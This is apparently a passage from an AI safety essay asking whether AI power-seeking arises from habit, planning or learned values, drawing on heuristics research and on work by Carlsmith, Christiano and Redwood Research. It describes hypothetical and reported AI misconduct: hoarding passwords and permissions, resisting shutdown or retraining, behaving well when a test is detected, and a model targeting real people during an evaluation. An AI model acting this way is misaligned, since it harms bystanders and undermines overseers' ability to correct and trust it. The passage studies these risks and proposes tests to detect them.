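The last column is the most informative because only a stored tendency predicts frequent requests there. The column for useless rights with reasoning on also matters, because people who had practised an old response could suppress it when they had enough time, and a model might do the same when it has room to reason.

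Several teams have tested parts of this design. Dubiński and colleagues switched reasoning off but measured general misconduct. Arghal and colleagues came closer to the second test with a maze containing a useless key, but they didn't compare runs with and without reasoning, and a key is a very limited kind of power. Wang, Jose and Stastny, and Alparslan and their colleagues did not vary whether control would be useful in their scenarios.

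In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation and varied how harmful the act would be. Telling the model that its target was a real person did not lower the rate of harmful acts, although the model often classed such acts as harmful when asked about them separately. This resembles a habit, since the model's stated judgment of the act did not determine whether it went ahead. But the model was free to reason in writing, and the act still offered a way to complete its task, so a planner that pursued only the task might have done the same. To tell a habit from such planning, researchers would have to make the act useless for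 the task and see whether the model still carried it out.

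## How far a learned shortcut carries into new settings

Making an act useless can expose a learned tendency to perform it only if that tendency carries over to the new situation. Critics of the argument about habits expect that learned shortcuts usually won't carry over to settings very different from those where they were learned. On this view, an agent with many useful habits would still have nothing like a general drive for power.

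A learned shortcut can fail in a new setting because it never starts, or because it starts when it doesn't help. A Londoner's habit of reaching for her travel card never starts on a farm holiday, because there are no station gates. Her habit of looking right before she crosses the road starts at every kerb in New York, although the nearest cars come from the left. The critics expect habits of acquisition to fail in the first way. Researchers who study heuristics mostly look at the second, and try to work out when a rule that does start will serve its user well.

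### A rule and its environment

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with an agent whose reasoning suits the limited information and computing power it has in its environment. In one of his examples, a homeowner settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price and treats any offer above it as satisfactory, whether it is $16,000 or $25,000. This rule makes sense if offers arrive one at a time and the owner has to answer each before seeing the next. If all the buyers bid on the same afternoon, the owner should take the highest bid.

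Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) write in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* that later researchers took up Simon's point about limited minds but largely neglected his point about environments. They use the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a rule and the structure of its environment, and on this view a rule is good or bad only in relation to an environment.

Gigerenzer and Todd (1999), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, describe a hospital that measured up to 19 things about each heart attack patient. A simpler procedure uses at most three. A patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 91 is high risk. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is low risk, and an older patient is high risk only if their heartbeat is abnormally fast. This procedure sorted patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods that used far more information. It would do badly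 in a maternity ward, because many healthy newborns have a systolic blood pressure below 91.

### Why a simple rule can beat a complex one

It seems odd that ignoring information could improve a decision. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain it with a standard result from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

A prediction method trained on a different sample of cases would make slightly different predictions. Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction across all the samples it could have been trained on. Variance is how much its predictions vary from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

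Suppose the right answer is 10. A crude rule predicts 8 whatever the sample, so its bias is 2, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error, leaving out noise, is 4. A flexible method predicts 7 after half the samples and 13 after the other half. Its predictions average 10, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9. Its mean squared error is therefore also 9, which is higher than the crude rule's despite that rule's bias.

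Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of varying flexibility to samples of 30 days. The most flexible curves fitted those days best, but a fairly simple curve best predicted temperatures outside the sample, because the more flexible ones had also fitted the sample's random variation.

They also review 20 comparisons in which a program had to predict which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. A heuristic called take-the-best goes through the clues in order of reliability and decides using the first one that differs between the two options. It made more accurate predictions than multiple regression, a standard statistical method, while using an average of 2.4 clues to regression's 7.7. In one artificial environment, however, it was less accurate than a version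 that also tracked how the clues depended on one another, even though take-the-best had no bias there.

### Dividing the money equally

A crude shortcut in investing is to split the money equally. The textbook method estimates each investment's average return and how the returns move together, then calculates the weights that best balance return and risk. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared equal division with 14 more sophisticated models on seven datasets and found that none of the models was consistently better.

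*1/N*, the paper's 2006 draft, gives an example of the calculation going wrong. Two investments have the same risk and the same true return of 8 percent a year, and they move almost in step (a correlation of 0.99). The best split is half and half, which equal division gives without any estimates. If the investor mistakenly puts the first one's return at 9 percent, the formula's answer is to place 635 percent of the money in it and bet 535 percent against the other.

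The draft measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average monthly return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The middle columns below are for the textbook method.

| Investments | Weights judged on the same data that set them | Weights judged on later months | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
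| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stocks grouped by size and book-to-market ratio | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The textbook method would earn far more for its risk than equal division if its estimates were perfect, but with estimates from the previous ten years it does worse in all three rows. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that with 25 investments it would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to come out ahead. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* observes that a theory that needs so much data is hard to rely on in practice.

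The optimizing models work best with a long record, few investments and a large true advantage over equal division. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and still found equal division hard to beat. Inventors of newer methods have claimed to beat it, but Bowei Li warns that tests on a few datasets are prone to selection bias.

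### New cases and new worlds

These results support simple rules, but they provide less evidence about new settings than they seem to. In the 20 comparisons, researchers fitted each method to half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, so methods fitted to some Chicago schools were tested on other Chicago schools.

Gigerenzer and Todd argue that simple rules also survive changes in the environment, because they depend on the strongest clues and strong clues tend to last. April is likely to be rainy in northern places year after year, while the date when flowers appear depends on many things that vary. This is plausible for modest changes. But a simple rule can fail completely once it leaves the range it came from. Suppose someone fits a year of temperatures with

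T = 20 − 15((d − 182)/182)²

where d is the number of days since January 1. The curve gives a sensible 5 degrees at New Year and 20 degrees in early July. For the following July it gives −40.

Equal division doesn't rely on such estimates, which can go out of date, so an investor can apply it to any list of funds. But the resulting mix of stocks and bonds depends on the list. Equal division puts 80 percent of the money in stocks if a pension plan offers four stock funds and one bond fund, but 20 percent if the plan offers one stock fund and four bond funds.

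Wallin and Gärdenfors object that the real skill behind successful heuristics is choosing a suitable one and learning which clues matter. If so, we can predict little about an agent's behaviour in a new setting from the shortcuts it has learned unless we also know what makes it use a particular one.

### Mismatch

Inherited rules have the same problem when an environment changes faster than natural selection can change them. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) gives the example of a taste for sweetness. When people gathered their food, the sweetest things available were fruit, yams and honey. In a modern shop they are candy and soda, and choosing the sweetest food can lead to diabetes.

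On their account, anyone who calls a behaviour a mismatch has to say what the mechanism behind it evolved to do, what rule it follows, and what its inputs and outputs are. The mechanism must be an adaptation, meaning an inherited, species-typical trait that selection kept because it solved a problem of survival or reproduction better than the alternatives. The present environment must also differ from the ancestral one, either in the cues that reach the mechanism or in the consequences of its output. The behaviour need not be harmful.

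Captive jays store peanuts through winters without shortage. If their motive to store is innate, they are a fair candidate for an inherited motive carried into a new setting, because captivity has changed what storing achieves. Human accumulation of money is a poor candidate so far, because nobody has shown that people inherit an urge to accumulate. Without that evidence, a difference between environments would not support the claim.

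Mismatch hypotheses are reputed to be hard to test, partly because nobody can observe the ancestral environment. Depression after childbirth, one of Li and colleagues' examples, illustrates the difficulty. Some researchers think it is a mismatch caused by modern conditions, such as less help from relatives, less sunshine and less exercise. Others think it is an adaptation that still works as it should, making a mother invest less when conditions for raising a child are poor. Both accounts predict more depression among mothers without support, and the correlations found so far fit both. Sunshine might distinguish them, since a dark winter should worsen mood on the mismatch account but is no obvious sign that a child will do badly. A mismatch hypothesis is more credible when it leads to a prediction that the rival account doesn't make.

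The taste for sweetness is still a problem for the critics, because it carried over from fruit and honey to candy. It operates more strongly in a candy shop than it did in a forest because its cue is sweetness itself, and the shop has more of it. How far a shortcut carries depends on where its cue appears, which can include settings where the shortcut isn't useful.

### Reasons to expect narrow habits

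Most learned habits of acquisition depend on cues that are much more specific to one setting than sweetness is. The gardener's habit of putting on his boots, for example, depended on being in the porch. A ramp, a shield and a budget are all resources, but they look nothing alike, so there is no evident reason why a network that has learned to approach one would approach another. Learned judgments can fail even within the game in which they were learned, as when KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones in Go.

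Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. According to a theorem in the paper, if one situation allows everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. But most real choices involve giving something up, and it may then be impossible to rank the options by power.

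Suppose a diplomat will get one of four postings by lot. She can strike one off the list, leaving each of the others a chance of 1/3. Or she can name a favourite, which then has a chance of 1/2 while the rest have 1/6 each. Her chance of a posting she likes is:

| The diplomat | Strikes one off | Names a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| would be happy anywhere but one place | 1 | 5/6 |
| would be happy in one place only | 1/3 | 1/2 |

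Her choice depends on how easily she is pleased, so ranking the two options by power would not predict it. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

Tarsney's agents maximize expected utility, and the proof doesn't involve learning. But if no ranking of this sort exists, there may be no general cue for "more power" that an agent could learn from experience and use safely everywhere. An agent could still learn an unreliable cue, such as "more money", which would work well in many settings but fail in others.

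Tarsney makes an important exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, which would appeal to most agents whatever their goals. But this does little to support the argument from habit, because hardly any agent will have practised acquiring such power.

### Reasons to expect broad ones

"Get more resources" works in more environments than most rules do, because in a great many environments resources last, can be exchanged for other things and sometimes run short. The CoinRun agent learned a narrower rule, "go right", which works only where the prize is on the right.

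Gathering general means also has the statistical advantage of a simple rule. A builder who has done three jobs could pack the tools those jobs needed, or take cash and buy tools on arrival. Packing from three examples is like choosing portfolio weights from ten years of data, and taking cash is like dividing the money equally. As with portfolios, the simple rule's advantage depends on having little data, so after 300 similar jobs the builder should pack the tools.

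A rule that would work in many settings will not necessarily be triggered in all of them, and varied training can help with this. If the useful resource in training is always a gold coin, an agent can succeed by seeking round yellow things. If the resource is coins in one game, fuel in another and votes in a third, the agent needs either a separate cue for each or one cue that covers what they have in common. The more forms the resource takes, the more separate cues a single abstract one replaces.

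A system that already has general concepts may need less varied training to carry a learned shortcut into new settings. A language model can tell that cloud credits work like money and that a moderator's account carries authority, even if its training never rewarded it for getting either. Recognizing these things does not by itself make the model want them. But narrow training can have wide effects in such models, as the experiments with insecure code and reward hacking showed, although what spread there looked more like a character than a desire for resources.

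### What the breadth should depend on

Variety in training can broaden or limit a learned tendency to seek a resource, depending on what varies. An agent that sees the resource in many forms should seek it in more settings, while one trained on cases where the resource only sometimes helps should learn when to stop.

| In training, the resource | was always useful | was sometimes useless |
|---|---|---|
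| always looked the same | seeks that object, useful or not | seeks that object when it helps |
| took many forms | seeks new forms too, useful or not | seeks new forms when they help |

The experiments with keys and chests belong in the top row. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often spare keys appeared in training, but not how keys looked. They also scored their agents on the substitute goals, which they never used in training. Agents that did badly on the intended goal tended to do well on the substitute, so they had kept both their learned preference and the skill to act on it in the unfamiliar levels. However, the levels were only mildly unfamiliar, and the result doesn't show that an agent would go after a resource it had never seen.

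The bottom-left cell is the dangerous one. To test whether agents end up there, researchers could train them on games in which coins, fuel and votes are always useful, then add an unfamiliar token that has no use. If the critics are right, the agents will ignore it.

How far a shortcut transfers depends as much on what the agent stored as on what it saw. The objection that learned shortcuts are too narrow to transfer is strong against habits, which need their old cue and their old means. It is much weaker against a learned value in an agent that can plan, because such an agent can find new means, like the retired lawyer who joins a sailing club. The agent still has to recognize the thing it values, so a learned value attached to an abstract cue should transfer most widely.

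How long the tendency lasts then depends on feedback, because a stored value falls only when the agent gets worse results than it expected. An agent that sees the outcome of only one attempt in ten needs about ten times as many attempts to give up a worthless act as one that sees every outcome. It takes a long time to find out that contacts, savings or influence are useless, since any of them might still help next year, so a preference for them could survive in a new setting long after a preference for empty boxes had gone. If learning has stopped altogether, as it has for a language model whose developers have fixed its weights, worse results than expected can change the model's conclusions in a particular conversation but not the tendency it brings to the next one.

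## Whether habitual power-seeking is more or less dangerous than planned power-seeking

Two office agents might ask for administrator rights at the start of every job, one out of habit and the other because it has worked out that the rights would help. The table compares them with a third agent that has come to value such rights for their own sake and plans how to get them.

| | Habit | Plan | Learned value with planning |
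|---|---|---|---|
| Finding new means | repeats the old ones | finds new ones | finds new ones |
| Hiding intentions | only if hiding is part of the habit | whenever hiding helps | whenever hiding helps |
| Once power is useless | continues until experience weakens the habit | stops | continues until experience weakens the value |
| Response to correction | ignores arguments, doesn't resist retraining | responds to arguments, may resist retraining | ignores arguments, may resist retraining |
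| Visibility in testing | appears wherever its cue does | may behave well if it detects the test | may behave well if it detects the test |
| Speed and scale | many quick, familiar steps | can take large, unfamiliar steps | can take large, unfamiliar steps |
| Coordination between copies | copies act alike without communicating | copies can divide the work if their goals agree | copies can divide the work if their values agree |

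Whether habitual or planned power-seeking is more dangerous depends on the harm. Planning matters most for seizing a country, but an agent can accumulate passwords it doesn't need through repetition alone.

### The case that habit is safer

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from advanced AI, describes the conditions an AI would have to meet to seek power as in typical takeover scenarios. The AI has to make plans, compare them using a model of the world and stick to the one it chooses. It also has to care about results far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, has little reason to hack into extra computers. Finally, seeking power has to be its best option, given the possible gains, the chance of failure and anything it would dislike doing along the way.

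An agent made only of habits doesn't plan, so it can't meet these conditions. But Carlsmith offers them only for the typical scenario. He calls it a real possibility that reinforcement could turn power from a useful means into something an AI values for its own sake. He sets this possibility aside because assessing it requires evidence about the motives that training produces.

Some alignment researchers also argue that amortized agents are less likely to change their behavior suddenly. More computing power can lead a planner to an act unlike any it has chosen before, but it only makes an amortized agent match its training data more closely, usually with diminishing returns. If the data contain few dangerous acts, better training should make such acts rarer. Developers might also be able to estimate in advance how the agent will behave in unfamiliar situations.

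Critics reply that developers can also use extra computing power to give the agent more experience. The agent may then come across the same harmful solutions a planner would find by searching, and removing them from its data could be as hard as removing them from the search. Steady improvement on familiar cases is also weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, which nobody can list in full. A network may learn to plan internally, as the Sokoban agent did, and developers can build a planning program around a network that doesn't.

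These replies rule out any general guarantee of safety, but an agent that really doesn't plan is still unlikely to find a long and unfamiliar route to power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accordingly list AI that follows only heuristics among the research directions that might make a takeover less likely without making misuse easier. The difficulty is that companies want AI that can carry out complicated projects, which require planning.

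### Incentives that a habit ignores

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of getting away with it. Suppose the money is worth 100 to her, failure would cost her 60, and she dislikes lying and stealing enough to count them as a cost of 20 either way. The theft is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 0

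If keeping her job is worth 30, she leaves the money alone. If weaker security raised her chance of success to 90 percent, the theft would be worth 64 and she would steal the money. The company can therefore influence her choice by changing its security, the consequences of getting caught or the quality of her job. It can also hire people with stronger scruples. Carlsmith notes that societies prevent crime in a similar way, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

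An agent that collects passwords out of habit doesn't weigh whether they are worth collecting, so it will keep collecting them even if it has everything it needs or is shown that they are useless. Overseers who read its reasoning may also find no mention of passwords, because the habit doesn't depend on reasoning about them.

The same simplicity makes a habit easier to remove. If the company locks the passwords away, the habitual agent won't look for a way around the lock. It also has no reason to resist retraining, whereas a planner might behave well during retraining to keep its goal.

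Carlsmith distinguishes AIs that work together to gain power from AIs that each seek it independently. Anyone who predicts a takeover by independent AIs has to explain why they would all turn against people at about the same time. Copies of one model are likely to share its faults. A shared habit could also explain the timing, because one new standard instruction might trigger it in every copy within an hour.

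If 10,000 copies of an AI each keep one unneeded password a day, they will have 70,000 after a week, even if they never communicate. The habit gives them no way to use those passwords together, but a human intruder or another AI that plans could use them.

### Patterns that expand their own influence

A tendency to gain influence can spread even if nobody intends it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples of patterns that tend to increase their own influence. Such patterns can come to dominate a large system unless they face competition or people suppress them.

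Suppose a company's AI agents leave notes for one another in a shared memory. At first, one note in 1,000 contains advice to ask for more access. In each round, agents copy notes with this advice 5 percent more often than other notes. After 142 rounds, half of all the notes contain the advice, although no agent tried to promote it.

Christiano expects machine learning to produce influence-seeking policies because it tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps those that perform well. Once policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will perform well, since good performance is a way to gain influence. Many different goals could lead to this behaviour, while the goal the developers intended is a narrower target. But Christiano adds that training changes policies gradually, so it might produce roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to seek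 influence.

Christiano's argument is only partly about habit. Selection can favour a pattern that involves no planning, but the policies that worry him most can predict how people will react, so they can time their misbehaviour in a way that a simple habit can't. They behave well while people can still correct them, and stop once enough automated systems could fail together that people couldn't recover.

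In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman objected that its wording hid how violent the outcome could be. A Vox article had taken "influence" to mean persuasion, though the systems Christiano described could come to control armies. Shulman thought the danger came from selection, which also explains why living things are adapted to survive and expand. Christiano agreed that the word was misleading and that military control was a central example. But he expected people to lose control before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, and he worried that talk of armies would make unity look like a solution.

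Shulman also doubted that AI would stay only partly under control for long. He thought that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo much of the earlier damage, but that if they could no longer reverse the damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

Another commenter, Richard Ngo, asked why the most influential systems would risk a catastrophe when they had the most to lose. He said that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that this didn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without coordinating especially closely. The example shows that coordination isn't always necessary, but those commanders could see what they would gain. Ngo still doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way.

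Jan Kulveit suggested that seeking influence may take more computation than simply doing the task, so penalizing computation might partly suppress influence-seeking. Amortization weakens this argument, because the penalty could remove the reasoning about influence and leave the behaviour as a habit.

### When a planner serves a learned value

An agent that values resources as ends in themselves and plans well may combine the persistence of a habit with a planner's ability to find new ways to acquire resources.

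In the three-state environment that Marklund and colleagues analysed, an agent stayed forever in a state that should have been only a step toward its goal. This happens when the mistaken reward x for that intermediate state satisfies

x > εM / (1 + ε)

where M is the reward for reaching the goal and ε is the chance per step of leaving the ordinary state. If M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the threshold is about 9.9. An agent that gives the intermediate state a reward of 9.8 passes through it, while one that gives it 10 never leaves. If the goal is ten times harder to get back to, with ε at 0.001, the threshold falls to about 1. Good optimization can thus turn a very slight liking for a means into complete devotion to it.

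Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Other researchers had trained an agent on a reward function learned from people's judgments. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It received learned rewards for being close to success, and finishing the level would have ended those rewards. Training optimized this behavior, so the agent may not have planned at all.

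They also consider an agent that people want to shut down, whose learned reward function gives it some credit for every step toward shutdown. The agent might then stay on so that it can keep taking such steps. It would resist shutdown without having reasoned that survival helps with its other goals, so telling it that survival is useless for them would make no difference.

An agent that wants power for its own sake also has instrumental reasons to seek it. Carlsmith compares such an agent to people who value money for itself and start businesses to make more of it. The agent's other values can still restrain it, just as Thorstad would not rob a bank however useful the money would be. This combination of motives is dangerous mainly when that restraint is weak, and when the agent has learned to value power as an end, so that disappointing results don't change how much it values power.

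### Motives that begin small

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses AIs that want to do well in the process that selects them. Such an AI might want a high reward on its current task, reinforcement for its current action, or to be the system people keep using. The essay distinguishes these motives from rote patterns, such as writing the expected answer into a program when a test is faulty. It suggests that rote patterns are probably less dangerous because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances.

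Correcting a rote pattern may require repairing the faulty tests and retraining the model on similar cases, whereas a fitness-seeker might change its behaviour as soon as it believes that developers will reward something else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests making honest agreements with such systems, since many would be content with rewards that people could easily provide. Such an agreement would not change a habit, and it could make a fitness-seeker easier to corrupt, because an adversary could offer the same rewards.

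Some tests would also work better on fitness-seekers than on AIs with power-seeking habits. Redwood Research discusses making an AI a genuine offer of control over its own reward in an isolated setting. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept if it believes the offer. A habit of collecting passwords might not show up in this test, because the offer doesn't resemble an ordinary task.

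Some planners could even become less dangerous if their unused ambitions fade in the way Mallen and Shlegeris described. An AI that once performed well only to serve a long-term ambition might come to want just to be selected, and it would then usually care about a shorter period. But it would still have reason to hide anything that would lead people to replace it, and it might take long-term power if it got the chance.

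An AI with limited motives may also become more ambitious after training. Redwood Research describes how one copy of an AI might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, because someone gave it a very ambitious task, or because its usual motive made little sense in a new situation. That copy could then pass the goal to others through shared notes or messages. If this happens in one run in 100,000, a million runs would produce about ten cases. Short-term motives give an AI less reason to spread them, so ambitious ones might prevail.

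The essay's real-world example is a period when Grok, the chatbot on X, often called itself MechaHitler. The episode shows that an odd trait can spread, but it involved no long-term plan. The account of growing ambition remains speculative, as the essay states.

### Erratic and systematic errors

Planned power-seeking over months requires an AI to keep pursuing the same aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they go wrong. They split each model's error over repeated attempts into consistent mistakes (bias) and varying ones (variance), and calculated

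incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

If a model's bias is 3 and its variance is 1, its total error is 10 and its incoherence is 0.1. If its bias is 1 and its variance is 9, its total error is still 10, but its incoherence is 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues usually gave models each problem at least 30 times. The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions don't fully explain this, because longer answers to the same question were much less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

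In one model family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a target. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move toward it reliably.

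These results count against long, steady plans more than against habits. If an AI has a 98 percent chance of staying on course at each step, and one slip ruins the plan, it completes a 100-step plan only 13 percent of the time. An AI that notices its mistakes can succeed much more often. A habit of keeping passwords can survive many slips, because each password the AI keeps adds to the total regardless of earlier slips. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance, though an AI often can't undo an action in the world and try again.

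The measure doesn't distinguish habits from plans. An agent that asks for useless rights in all 30 runs is making a systematic error either way. The tasks also had clear, correct targets, and Hägele and colleagues worry that systematic errors would dominate if developers trained capable models on the wrong objective. The leading models they tested date from 2025, so later ones may be more consistent.

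### Training and testing for each danger

Varied training is most useful against habits. A planner learns less from tasks where administrator rights don't help, because it can already tell that the rights are useless. Redwood Research warns that developers who also train against every case of misconduct they notice may be left with an AI whose motives are harder to detect.

Tests in which power has no use can expose a habit or a learned value, but they need many trials. If an agent requests rights it has no use for in 1 percent of jobs, a set of 100 independent trials has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, and a set of 300 has a 5 percent chance. A planner can pass all of these trials, so developers also need tests in which power would help but the agent has no permission to take it. Repeating each test shows whether an improper request is a steady tendency or an occasional error.

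Developers can also compare what an agent acquires with what it uses. An agent that holds 40 permissions at the end of a job but has used only six deserves investigation, regardless of its written reasoning. This comparison could catch power-seeking that comes from a habit, a plan or a learned value, though it would sometimes flag sensible caution. An agent may keep a reserve because it can't foresee what the job will require, as the government agencies did when they held money back for emergencies. A sensible reserve should shrink once the uncertainty has passed.

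Testing an agent once before release is enough only if its tendencies don't change afterwards. Agents that share notes can pick up new habits or motives from one another, so developers need to repeat the tests while the agents are in use.
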